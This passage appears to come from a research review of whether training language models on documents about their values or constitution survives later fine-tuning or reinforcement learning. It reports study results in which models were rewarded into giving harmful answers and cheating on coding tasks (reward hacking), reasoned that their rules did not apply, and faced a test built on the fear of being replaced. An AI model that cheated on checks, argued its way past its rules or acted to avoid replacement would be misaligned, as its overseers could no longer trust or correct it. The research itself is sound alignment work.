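Conflict with later training is the best-tested reason for the different results. The documents helped when Li and colleagues' later training examples supported the spec, but most of the benefit disappeared when Baines and colleagues added contrary examples. Baines and colleagues then repeated this with Li and colleagues' spec and Qwen2.5. With no contrary examples, the model took harmful actions in 6% of cases. This rose to 31% when 2% of the examples were contrary, and to 67%, the original assistant's rate, when 20% were.

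The documents still gave some protection, since a model that had not been trained on them reached 65% after fine-tuning on the same 2% mixture. Qwen3 was more resistant and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples were contrary. Li and colleagues had reported a flatter curve for Qwen2.5. According to Baines and colleagues, however, that curve began at about 50% with no contrary examples, although the main result for the same training was 5%. The high starting point left little room for the rate to rise.

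In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, a constitution of five rules in three stages, using documents, example answers and rewards for following the rules. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking them.

One experiment rewarded harmful answers whenever a request came in a particular disguise. The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The constitution-trained models had reached 60% by then, and caught up by step 120. A model whose constitution lacked the rule against harm changed just as slowly, so the rule does not explain the delay. The constitution-trained models also retained their rules. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model.

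Another experiment rewarded cheating on coding tasks, and the constitution-trained models learned to cheat there too. On short writing tasks, however, they still cheated about half as often as the original model after the same training. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that gains may have lasted through reinforcement learning in Anthropic's research because the rewards there did not oppose the values. That is plausible, although the two projects differ in many other ways.

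Values can fade even when later training doesn't directly conflict with them. One of the five rules was to favour America, and this preference often weakened after reinforcement learning, even when the rewards had nothing to do with it. Training on unrelated examples similarly weakened the effect of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's animal documents.

Training on documents before fine-tuning can also reduce how much bad behavior a model learns from fine-tuning examples. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a base model with 120 billion parameters on documents about a special mode, marked by a new token, in which AI systems misbehave for research purposes. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous financial, medical and sports advice, with a prompt stating that it was in this mode. When tested without that prompt, it gave risky advice 21% of the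 time, compared with 49% for a model given the same fine-tuning without the documents. It still learned harmless habits from the examples, such as answering in German.

All the advice in that experiment was bad, yet the documents helped, because they gave the model a reason not to behave that way elsewhere. The 164 Coin examples came with no such explanation. The documents did not fully prevent the bad behaviour, though, and prompts similar to those used in training could bring it back. A simpler method worked at least as well. It includes an open request for harmful advice in the training prompts and leaves that request out afterwards.

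### Other possible reasons

The type of document matters, but researchers have compared types only within their own experiments. In Gemma 3 12B, the usual Charter documents raised Charter choices from 22% to 65%, while documents without worked examples raised them to 37%. Li and colleagues found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to twist those rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, the explanations cut the rate from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules cut it to 12%. Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between constitutions with and without reasons, but the reason they gave was American interests, which is an unusual reason to be honest. OpenAI used stories about particular choices and no spec. Nobody has tested documents about a spec with the same reasoning training, so the type of document could explain OpenAI's result.

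The lack of safety training in OpenAI's experiment could be just as important. In Li and colleagues' work, the documents and the fine-tuning worked much better together than either did alone, and OpenAI's models had no later examples of good behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that safety training might strengthen the effect of the documents or interfere with it. The researchers did not test this directly by training the same models with and without safety training. Khursheed and colleagues came closest, by continuing to reward answers that followed the constitution on some prompts while rewarding harmful answers on others. This reduced the final rate of harmful answers to 65%, but a similar measure did not reduce cheating on code.

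Baines and colleagues tested model size. The table shows how often each model chose the Charter's crew, first for the control version and then for the version trained on Charter documents:

| Model | Document tokens read | Neutral fine-tuning | With 2% Coin examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 22% → 65% | 8% → 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 million | 26% → 62% | 6% → 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 43% → 75% | 10% → 5% |
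| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 37% → 90% | 5% → 13% |

A model with four billion parameters did not respond to the documents, however many it was trained on. All the larger models learned the motive, but almost all of them lost it when the Coin examples appeared. More text did not solve the problem, as GLM's rate with the Coin examples was 13% after 190 million tokens of Charter documents and 17% after a billion (250 million, read four times). Model size therefore can't explain why small studies succeeded and larger ones failed. O'Brien and colleagues also found no simple trend with size. Their method worked at 120 billion parameters but not reliably at 30 billion or 550 billion in the same family, which they attribute to sensitivity to the training settings.

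The explanation that fits OpenAI's results most directly is that the documents have less effect on tests that resemble them less. The effect was clear on scenarios like those in the documents, weaker on related scenarios and absent on average in tests of agents. But the tests also differed in format and in whether the model had tools, so they don't show which kind of difference matters.

Li and colleagues' email test suggests that the subject of the training material may matter more than its format. Their documents and conversations did not resemble an agent's work, but the spec addressed the fear of being replaced, which was the temptation in the test. Google DeepMind used a broader list of values and tested Gemini on situations unlike its fine-tuning data, such as a therapy session with a deluded client and office work under pressure to break rules. Fine-tuning on examples of those values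 improved results on all four tests, and midtraining improved results on most of them.
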